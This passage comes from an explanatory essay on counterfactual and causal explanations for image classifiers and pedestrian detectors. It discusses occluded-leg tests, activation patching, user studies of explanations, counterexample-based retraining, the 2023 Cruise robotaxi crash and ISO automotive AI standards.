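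The cue might not even belong to the object. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a photograph of a tennis player that a common classifier labelled "racket". Their program found three separate patches that were each enough to produce the label. Two included part of the racket, but the third was a piece of the player's shorts. The classifier's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either of the others (about 0.23). Uncovering the shorts in an otherwise masked photograph could therefore change the label to "racket" with no racket in view. I doubt anyone would conclude from that change that the classifier had a concept of a racket, but inferring a concept of legs from a changed detection follows the same reasoning.

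### Behaving the same way elsewhere

The height detector shows how a result can fail to generalize. If the person moves back until they are 100 pixels tall, the detector returns 0.42 and misses them, even though both legs are visible.

Real classifiers can be more erratic. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small patch of a photograph was enough for the label "ladybug". Adding no more than 20 further pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, while the whole photograph was again a "ladybug". In technical terms, the classifier is not monotonic: showing it more of the original image can undo an answer that less of the image supported. So if legs visible to the knee produce a detection, the engineer can't assume that legs visible to the ankle will too. (The patch sat on a blank background, which is an odd thing to show a classifier, so such reversals may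 be rarer in complete street scenes.)

The causal definitions apply to one image at a time, so they don't show how the detector treats hidden legs in general. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that responsibility does not give a global explanation of a classifier's behaviour. The engineer has to repeat the test on many scenes to find the general pattern.

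### Several changes that would each have worked

Changes other than showing the legs might also have produced a detection, such as lightening the wall behind the person's head or moving the person two metres closer. If each change works by itself, the hidden legs, the dark wall and the distance each have a responsibility of 1, so we can't use responsibility to rank them.

Ties like this may be common. Suppose a detector reports a person whenever any five of ten body parts are visible, and four are visible now. Revealing a knee works, and so does revealing a hip or a foot. All six possible reports would be true. For a fully visible person, the number of different minimal sets that are enough for detection is

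$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

Chockler and colleagues use a similar example, a classifier that counts green pixels, to prove that the number of explanations for one image can grow exponentially with its size.

Their 2021 paper already allows for this. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when everything else is masked, and it notes that one image can have several. To find one, the program divides the image into four parts and tests the combinations of masked and unmasked parts. It then subdivides the parts with some responsibility for the label and repeats the test. It does this from 50 random starting divisions, averages the results, and adds pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. The result is an approximation because an exact search would take too long.

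Chockler and colleagues designed their method for partly hidden objects, where the visible evidence may lie in separate pieces. They added obstacles to ordinary photographs and checked whether the explanations avoided them. More than 60% avoided the obstacle completely, almost 20 percentage points better than RISE, which D-RISE builds on. The test assumes that an obstacle can't be part of the reason for the label. That seems fair for planted patches but is less safe for parked cars. People and cars often appear together in street scenes, so a detector trained on such scenes might use one as evidence for the other.

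The later search for multiple explanations found at least two sufficient patches that did not overlap in 3,590 of 3,923 photographs (92%). When the patches also had to keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence, the number fell to 1,871 (48%). A one-patch explanation is therefore often one of several equally true ones, though how often depends on how much confidence the patches must keep.

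These results concern positive labels. When the model misses an object, the question is instead what to add so that the model detects it, and the list of possible additions is open-ended. The engineer tested the legs because they seemed the likely cause. A colleague who suspected the wall could have reported the wall as the explanation, with equally good evidence.

### Edits that make sense to people

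People naturally prefer explanations in terms of objects, such as a car that blocks the road. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing such objects also changes a model's answer. The study edited street photographs that a model had labelled "stop" to try to change the label to "move".

For each photograph, the program finds a similar scene with the other label and lists the objects that differ. It then works out the smallest set of additions, removals and replacements, counting a swap between related objects as a smaller change than a swap between unrelated ones. Stable Diffusion makes these edits one at a time until the label changes or no edits remain. In a survey, 31 people marked the step in each sequence at which they thought the answer should become "move". They also judged whether the images had severe visual flaws.

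| Model | Edits until the model's answer changed | Edits until people's answer changed | Images judged visually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70% |

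The first four are conventional image classifiers, and the others are general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 that accept images. In one scene, a car blocked the way. The first edit removed the car, and both the people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped answering "stop". DenseNet kept answering "stop" until the sixth edit, by which time the program had also removed a pavement and a building and added a halo.

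The intermediate steps show that removing the car was not enough by itself to change DenseNet's answer. An engineer who saw only the first and last pictures would probably have thought it was. Removing the car might still have been necessary. To find out, the engineer would have to put the car back into the final picture.

Spanos and colleagues conclude that the conventional classifiers don't share people's understanding of the scene. I think the gap is real but smaller than the numbers indicate. Each sequence ended when the model's answer changed, so people couldn't choose a later step than the model's, only answer that the label never changed. The comparison could therefore hardly have shown people needing more edits than the model. Visual flaws also build up with each edit, and the later flips may be responses to those flaws. The researchers describe the survey as small and its results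 as early.

The general-purpose models weren't perfectly aligned with people either. The edits that most often changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from "stop" to "move" included removing cars and people, but also poles and streetlights, even though a roadside pole is rarely a reason to stop.

If revealing the legs of the person behind the car changes the score, that doesn't show that the model recognised them as legs. Spanos and colleagues give the example of a generator that adds a blob resembling a bus. The label changes, but it remains unclear whether the classifier recognised a bus or merely responded to different pixels.

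### Borrowing pixels instead of drawing legs

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), from Chockler's group, deliberately does not try to make meaningful edits. Its method starts with a scan classified as healthy and finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. It takes the pixel values from the part of the second scan that was sufficient for the "diseased" label, then gradually shifts the values in a small patch of the first scan towards them until the label changes. If the label doesn't change, the method tries a larger patch.

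The method changed the label on 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin photographs while staying within a set distance from the original. The altered patch need not look like a tumour. If a small smudge of the right brightness is enough for the classifier to predict "diseased", the researchers want to expose that weakness. They also argue that avoiding an image generator removes doubt about whether the result reflects the classifier or the generator. The edit can still introduce artefacts such as hard edges and unfamiliar textures.

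The engineer could use the same idea to check the result from the completed legs. They could take the colours from the legs of a similar pedestrian whom the detector found, and shift part of the car door towards those colours without drawing any legs. If that also produced a detection, the evidence that the detector relies on legs would be much weaker. Because this is a searched edit, though, the engineer would also have to try the same colour change on many other photographs.

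### Evidence from inside the detector

Finding out whether the detector already has information about legs it can't see requires measuring its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The full-height boxes around half-hidden people in the KITTI test hint that a detector can have this information. To produce those boxes, the network must estimate roughly where the feet would be, perhaps from the size of the head. The low score shows that this estimate isn't enough to make the detector confident.

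Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the hidden knees are bent. Work on completing the outlines of occluded objects suggests that general-purpose vision models may contain some of the information needed. *Learnable Shape Prototypes with Occlusion-Geometry-Guided Injection for Amodal Instance Segmentation* (2026) predicts hidden shapes from the activations of DINOv2, a vision model whose weights it keeps fixed. But it also adds trained components, which may themselves supply much of the knowledge of shapes.

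A model's ordinary training may also teach it to give the wrong answer. *OccJEPA* (2026) starts from a video model trained to predict the features of masked patches. The correct answer for each patch was whatever the video showed there, including any obstacle, which in the street scene would be the car door. To get the model to predict the body behind the door, *OccJEPA* trains it further on examples with complete outlines.

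A successful probe still wouldn't show that the detector uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated this with a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, up to ten per image, until it made no errors. They then compared probes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another:

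$$h^{\,l}_{\text{target},\,i}\leftarrow h^{\,l}_{\text{source},\,i}$$

Here *l* is the layer and *i* is the image patch. If copying the activations moves the target's prediction towards the source's, those activations influence the prediction.

In the final layers, probes could read the total count from a single object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. Since the copied object was the same in both images, its activations evidently included some information about how many other objects there were. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images, although these showed shapes on a grid, which are very different from street scenes.

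An engineer could run the detector on the original and completed photographs and copy activations from the second run into the first. With *x* for the original, *x′* for the completed picture and $f_{\text{patched}}$ for the score after copying, the share of the effect that the copied part accounts for is

$$\frac{f_{\text{patched}}-f(x)}{f(x')-f(x)}$$

If the two pictures score 0.31 and 0.80, and copying only the activations at the legs' position raises the lower score to 0.70 (invented numbers), those activations account for about 80% of the difference. Repeating this at each layer would show where the information about the legs enters and where it stops affecting the score. A more revealing test would copy the activations from the picture with the grey column. If they raised the score as much as the legs' activations at every layer, the detector would probably be responding to something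 that legs and columns share.

However, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to language models, warns that the results depend on which inputs are compared, how large a part is copied and how the effect is measured. An engineer who compares the legs with a car will get a different result from one who compares them with a hedge.

A related 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues fills in a detector's activations for hidden parts, starting from stored activations for fully visible pedestrians. The detector then scores the person again. On the heavily occluded people in CityPersons, this cut one detector's log-average miss rate from 49.5% to 42.8%. Four other detectors improved by 2.9 to 4.7 points.

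One of their checks resembles the hedge in the engineer's controls. When they filled the hidden parts with random activations from the background instead, one detector's miss rate rose from 45.9% to 49.5%. Removing the obstacle's activations was therefore not enough. The filling had to resemble a pedestrian, though not that particular one, since the stored activations were averages over many people and the number of stored types hardly mattered. This suggests that these modified detectors, at least, had lacked evidence of a body in roughly the right place, which is consistent with both a leg detector and something cruder.

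### When the mechanism doesn't matter

To learn whether the detector would have found the person with the legs visible, an engineer only needs to run it on suitable pictures. The height detector and the leg detector both find the standing person in trousers, so for this question the engineer doesn't need to know which one is in the car. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* makes the same point about causes and responsibility, which anyone can compute by treating the classifier as a black box.

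The reply also holds for rates. If the engineer tests 500 photographs from the car's own camera, showing the legs might produce a detection in 15% of the misses. Provided the completions are good, 15% is a sound estimate for similar streets, even if the engineer can't explain why the detections changed.

A pattern found in the tested cases stops holding when new cases differ in a way that matters to the detector's mechanism. Suppose one detector relies on legs and another on height. Tests on a fleet's photographs of standing people in trousers would not reveal that the first might miss people in floor-length skirts, or that the second might miss people sitting on the kerb. The right repair also depends on the mechanism. More training photographs of partly hidden legs might help the first detector, while the second might need photographs of people at a wider range of distances. The original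 changed detection doesn't show which repair to choose.

Kelly and Chockler write that their sets of sufficient and necessary pixels reveal important information about a model's inner workings. This is true in a limited sense, because each result rules out some mechanisms. For example, a single picture with a grey column would rule out one of our two imaginary detectors. But the engineer has to think of trying the column first, and an outside observer can't distinguish between mechanisms that agree on every picture tried so far.

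## Do these explanations help engineers and accident investigators?

An engineer may be able to use a changed detection, for example to predict the detector's next failure or choose better training images, even without knowing which mechanism produced the change. To find out whether explanations help people do these things, researchers have to test people as well as models.

### Spotting a flaw and predicting an answer

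Zemni and colleagues ran an online study of OCTET, their method of editing street scenes by search. The volunteers were familiar with deep learning, and the published answers come from two groups of about 20 people each. Everyone saw 16 street photographs, each with a classifier's decision on whether the car could turn right. One group also saw a counterfactual image for each photograph. Both groups then guessed the classifier's decisions on 12 new photographs without seeing any explanations.

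Half of the classifier's decisions in each set were wrong, so people who judged for themselves whether the car could turn right would have matched its decisions only half the time. To do better, they had to work out how the classifier behaved.

The volunteers also described the classifier's behaviour in their own words. The researchers knew that, when deciding whether the car could turn right, it wrongly responded to cars on the left as well. Of the people who had seen counterfactual images, 65% mentioned this flaw, compared with nobody in the other group. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. People without explanations noticed some patterns, such as the effect of double yellow lines, but not this unexpected one. One person who had seen the explanations asked whether the training images included mirror-image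 copies with unchanged labels, which an engineer could check in a few minutes.

Noticing a flaw in a model doesn't guarantee better predictions of its output for individual images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested people with machine-learning experience on a classifier that detects whether a photograph contains a bus or train. Participants first studied 32 pairs of images, each a photograph and a copy with a large, randomly placed rectangle blurred, and saw the classifier's output for both. For 12 new pairs, they saw only its output for the original and predicted whether blurring would change it.

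Some participants also received heat maps, either only while studying or both while studying and during the test. Two kinds came from standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. The third, called an oracle, was an artificial map designed to reveal the answer.

| Heat map | Correct, map only while studying | Correct, map also in the test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
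| Oracle | 54.2% | 68.1% |

People without heat maps got 56.9% right, and none of the other results differed significantly from that. The percentages suggest groups of only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, the heat maps may have distracted people from a simple pattern. Blurring didn't change the classifier's answer when it had found no bus or train in the original. Of the people without heat maps, 83% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those given SmoothGrad or GradCAM.

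This study was about heat maps, but all participants also saw 32 counterfactual pairs made by hiding parts of an image. Those who saw only the pairs still predicted poorly. Random blurs are hard to learn from because they cover different things each time. A consistent change, such as always revealing the legs, might teach people more, although neither study tested that.

Asking people whether they trust an explanation can't replace these tests. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a newer user study, examined ways of visualising the behaviour of biased models. The design of a visualisation significantly affected how well people understood the model, how much they trusted it and whether they perceived its bias. Trust fell as understanding rose, which makes sense because someone who understands a biased model has a reason to distrust it. An engineer might find vivid before-and-after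 photographs of a pedestrian convincing even if the hidden legs had nothing to do with why the model missed the pedestrian.

### From a changed detection to a repair

Suppose an engineer collects 500 cases in which a detector missed a half-hidden pedestrian, and the detector finds 75 of those pedestrians when the engineer edits the images to show their legs (these numbers are invented). Suppose also that control images rule out the car and the editing as causes. The obvious repair is to train the detector on more people whose legs are hidden, so that it learns to find them from the parts that are visible.

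The completed images don't help much with this, because they show the legs. The engineer needs the photographs from before completion, or photographs of fully visible people with cars pasted over their legs. The pasted photographs are easier to label correctly, because the originals show how far down the body extends.

After retraining, the engineer should count misses and false boxes on photographs that were not used for the diagnosis or the training. Repairs like this don't always work. As described earlier, covering parts of people during training clearly improved results on the hard cases in one dataset but slightly worsened results on the hard cases in another.

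Engineers could check whether the repair worked for the expected reason by repeating the leg test on those photographs with both the old and the new detector. If misses fell from 500 to 440, and the number correctable by showing the legs fell from 75 to 20, most of the improvement probably came from people whose hidden legs had mattered. If misses fell by the same amount but the correctable number stayed at 75, the extra training probably helped in some other way.

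Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) automated a similar cycle for image classifiers in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.) Their program edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer. A "teacher", either a person or another model, then judges whether the edit changed the feature the classifier is supposed to recognise.

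Suppose a blond-hair classifier, like the one described earlier, has partly learned to recognise women. The search might then change the classifier's answer by making a blond woman's face look masculine. The teacher labels the edited picture "blond" because the hair is still blond, and the picture is added to the training set. If the edit had darkened the hair, the picture would have received the new label instead. The classifier then trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle can repeat.

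Ordinary accuracy can hide this sort of flaw. One of the five test collections contains 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries. The classifier should tell two stages of development apart by their layers of cells, but follicles at the later stage also tend to be larger. A classifier that judged only by size would be right about 82% of the images, while getting every large early follicle and every small late one wrong. Bender and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy over the four combinations of stage and size:

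$$\text{average group accuracy}=\tfrac14\big(A_{\text{early, small}}+A_{\text{early, large}}+A_{\text{late, small}}+A_{\text{late, large}}\big)$$

The size-only classifier scores just 50% on this measure. It is a close relative of the imaginary detector that only measured height.

| Task | Misleading cue | Before repair | Best other method | With generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
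| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of a follicle | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The method performed best on four of the five tasks, even though the researchers gave the rival methods information about which images contained the misleading cue. But in most of the experiments, its teacher was a model trained on data without the misleading correlation, an advantage an engineer would seldom have. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but the researchers tested this only on simple pictures of squares. When a teacher gave random answers, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

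The repair also depended on the search method. The results in the table used SCE, which follows a smoothed copy of the classifier. On the tissue samples, replacing SCE with ACE left the accuracy at 55.3%, while DiME lowered it to 48.4% and FastDiME to 50.8%.

For pedestrians, the cycle could start with people the detector already detects. A search would alter each photograph until the detector no longer detected the person, perhaps by extending a parked car over the legs. A human teacher would confirm that the person was still there, and the altered photograph would join the training set with its original bounding box. The training set would then include people with hidden legs whom the current detector misses. Bender and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for a detector.

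### The crash of a Cruise robotaxi

An accident investigator has to explain a single event, usually one involving a whole vehicle. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that it had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced the report's separate timelines together. The main events were these, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian:

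| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the Cruise car's lane against the signal. The car tracks her and accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. |
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for her and for a human-driven Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her. |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The Cruise car loses track of her and recognises her only intermittently. |
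| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. |
| −0.25 | It begins to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again and drags her about 6 metres. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the collision to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs, but after the impact it never classified or tracked them or the pedestrian. Unlike the person behind the parked car, she had visible legs, but these are not always enough for the software to recognize a person. Perhaps that isn't surprising in this case, since most of the rest of her body was under the car.

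Exponent's analysis suggests a semifactual: even if the software had recognised the legs as part of a person, the car would still have moved off. The car's collision system treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the missing label made no difference to how the car responded after the impact.

The software's error about her position did matter. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid all of her except one raised leg from its lidar, the laser scanners that supplied the tracking data. That data put her in the wrong place, and the collision system classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from treating the spot as a stopping place. Better recognition of her body might have helped indirectly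 by keeping the track accurate, but a "pedestrian" label alone would not have been enough.

The car eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

Completing hidden body parts would have revealed nothing about two other problems, which arose while she was in full view and the software was detecting her correctly. First, the car accelerated as she crossed its lane because its prediction model forecast that she would be clear by the time the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down, or otherwise take care, for people in a crosswalk. Second, the software predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that could meet, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them.

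Investigators disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it could have done so by requesting full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the car would have had no time to recognise her after she landed. Koopman concludes that there was enough time if the car had responded immediately. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, and a car that reacted to that collision would have had about two seconds before it needed to brake. Exponent says that the second collision may have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Koopman advises readers to assume that the published reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, and parts of the technical analysis are redacted.

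Exponent answered its "what if" questions with recorded sensor data, design documents and calculations of stopping distance. Investigators could also have used a generated image to test, for example, whether the software would have classified the legs if more of the body had been visible beside the car. But to find out whether the car would then have stayed still, they would also have had to pass the new detection through the tracker, the collision system and the planner.

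### How many misses lead to a crash?

A car's software receives many images a second, and a tracker can keep track of an object that the detector briefly misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped car. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

A detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian in one image is likely to miss them in the next, because successive images are nearly identical. A run of 14 misses is therefore more likely than it would be if each image had an independent 50% chance of a miss, in which case it would occur about once in 16,000 sequences. The engineer therefore has to repeat the test on the whole sequence, showing the same legs in each image, and record the longest run of misses with the legs visible and with them hidden.

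This can change how important the legs appear. If showing the legs produced a detection in every eighth image, the detector would still miss the person most of the time, but a tracker like the one in the example would never lose the person. Turning an isolated miss into a detection might not change the car's behaviour, because the tracker would have kept following the person anyway.

### Reviews and safety standards

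*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) systematically reviews 84 publications from a September 2023 search. Only five used interpretable methods for safety validation, such as generating understandable examples of failures. Many others added an explanation, often a heat map, to an existing model, and the review calls the evaluation of these methods "usually cursory". It concludes that such explanations are useful but not sufficient for regulators and courts, because they can be inconsistent or wrong.

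The review also found a gap between research on what users need and research on explaining driving software, and it recommends evaluating explanations with the people who would use them. In one study it covers, people found object-based explanations more persuasive than pixel-based ones. The explanations in that study didn't necessarily match the model's decisions, so a persuasive explanation could still be wrong.

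When Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote, no standard explicitly covered AI that learns from data in automated driving. ISO 21448, an existing standard, deals with hazards that arise when a system has no fault but doesn't perform well enough. The Cruise crash seems to fit that description, since Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to it.

The International Organization for Standardization has since published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification for AI in production vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue convincingly that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

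ISO's contents list includes categories of evidence, the safety analysis of datasets, testing, data from vehicles in use, and the retraining and revalidation of models. None of these headings mentions explanations, although the text beneath them may. An engineer could still use the leg test in such a process to justify requiring more training images of people with hidden legs. Evidence that the vehicle had become safer would have to come from the tests after retraining.

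ISO lists the specification as due for revision. In March 2026, it abandoned a proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have covered general requirements.
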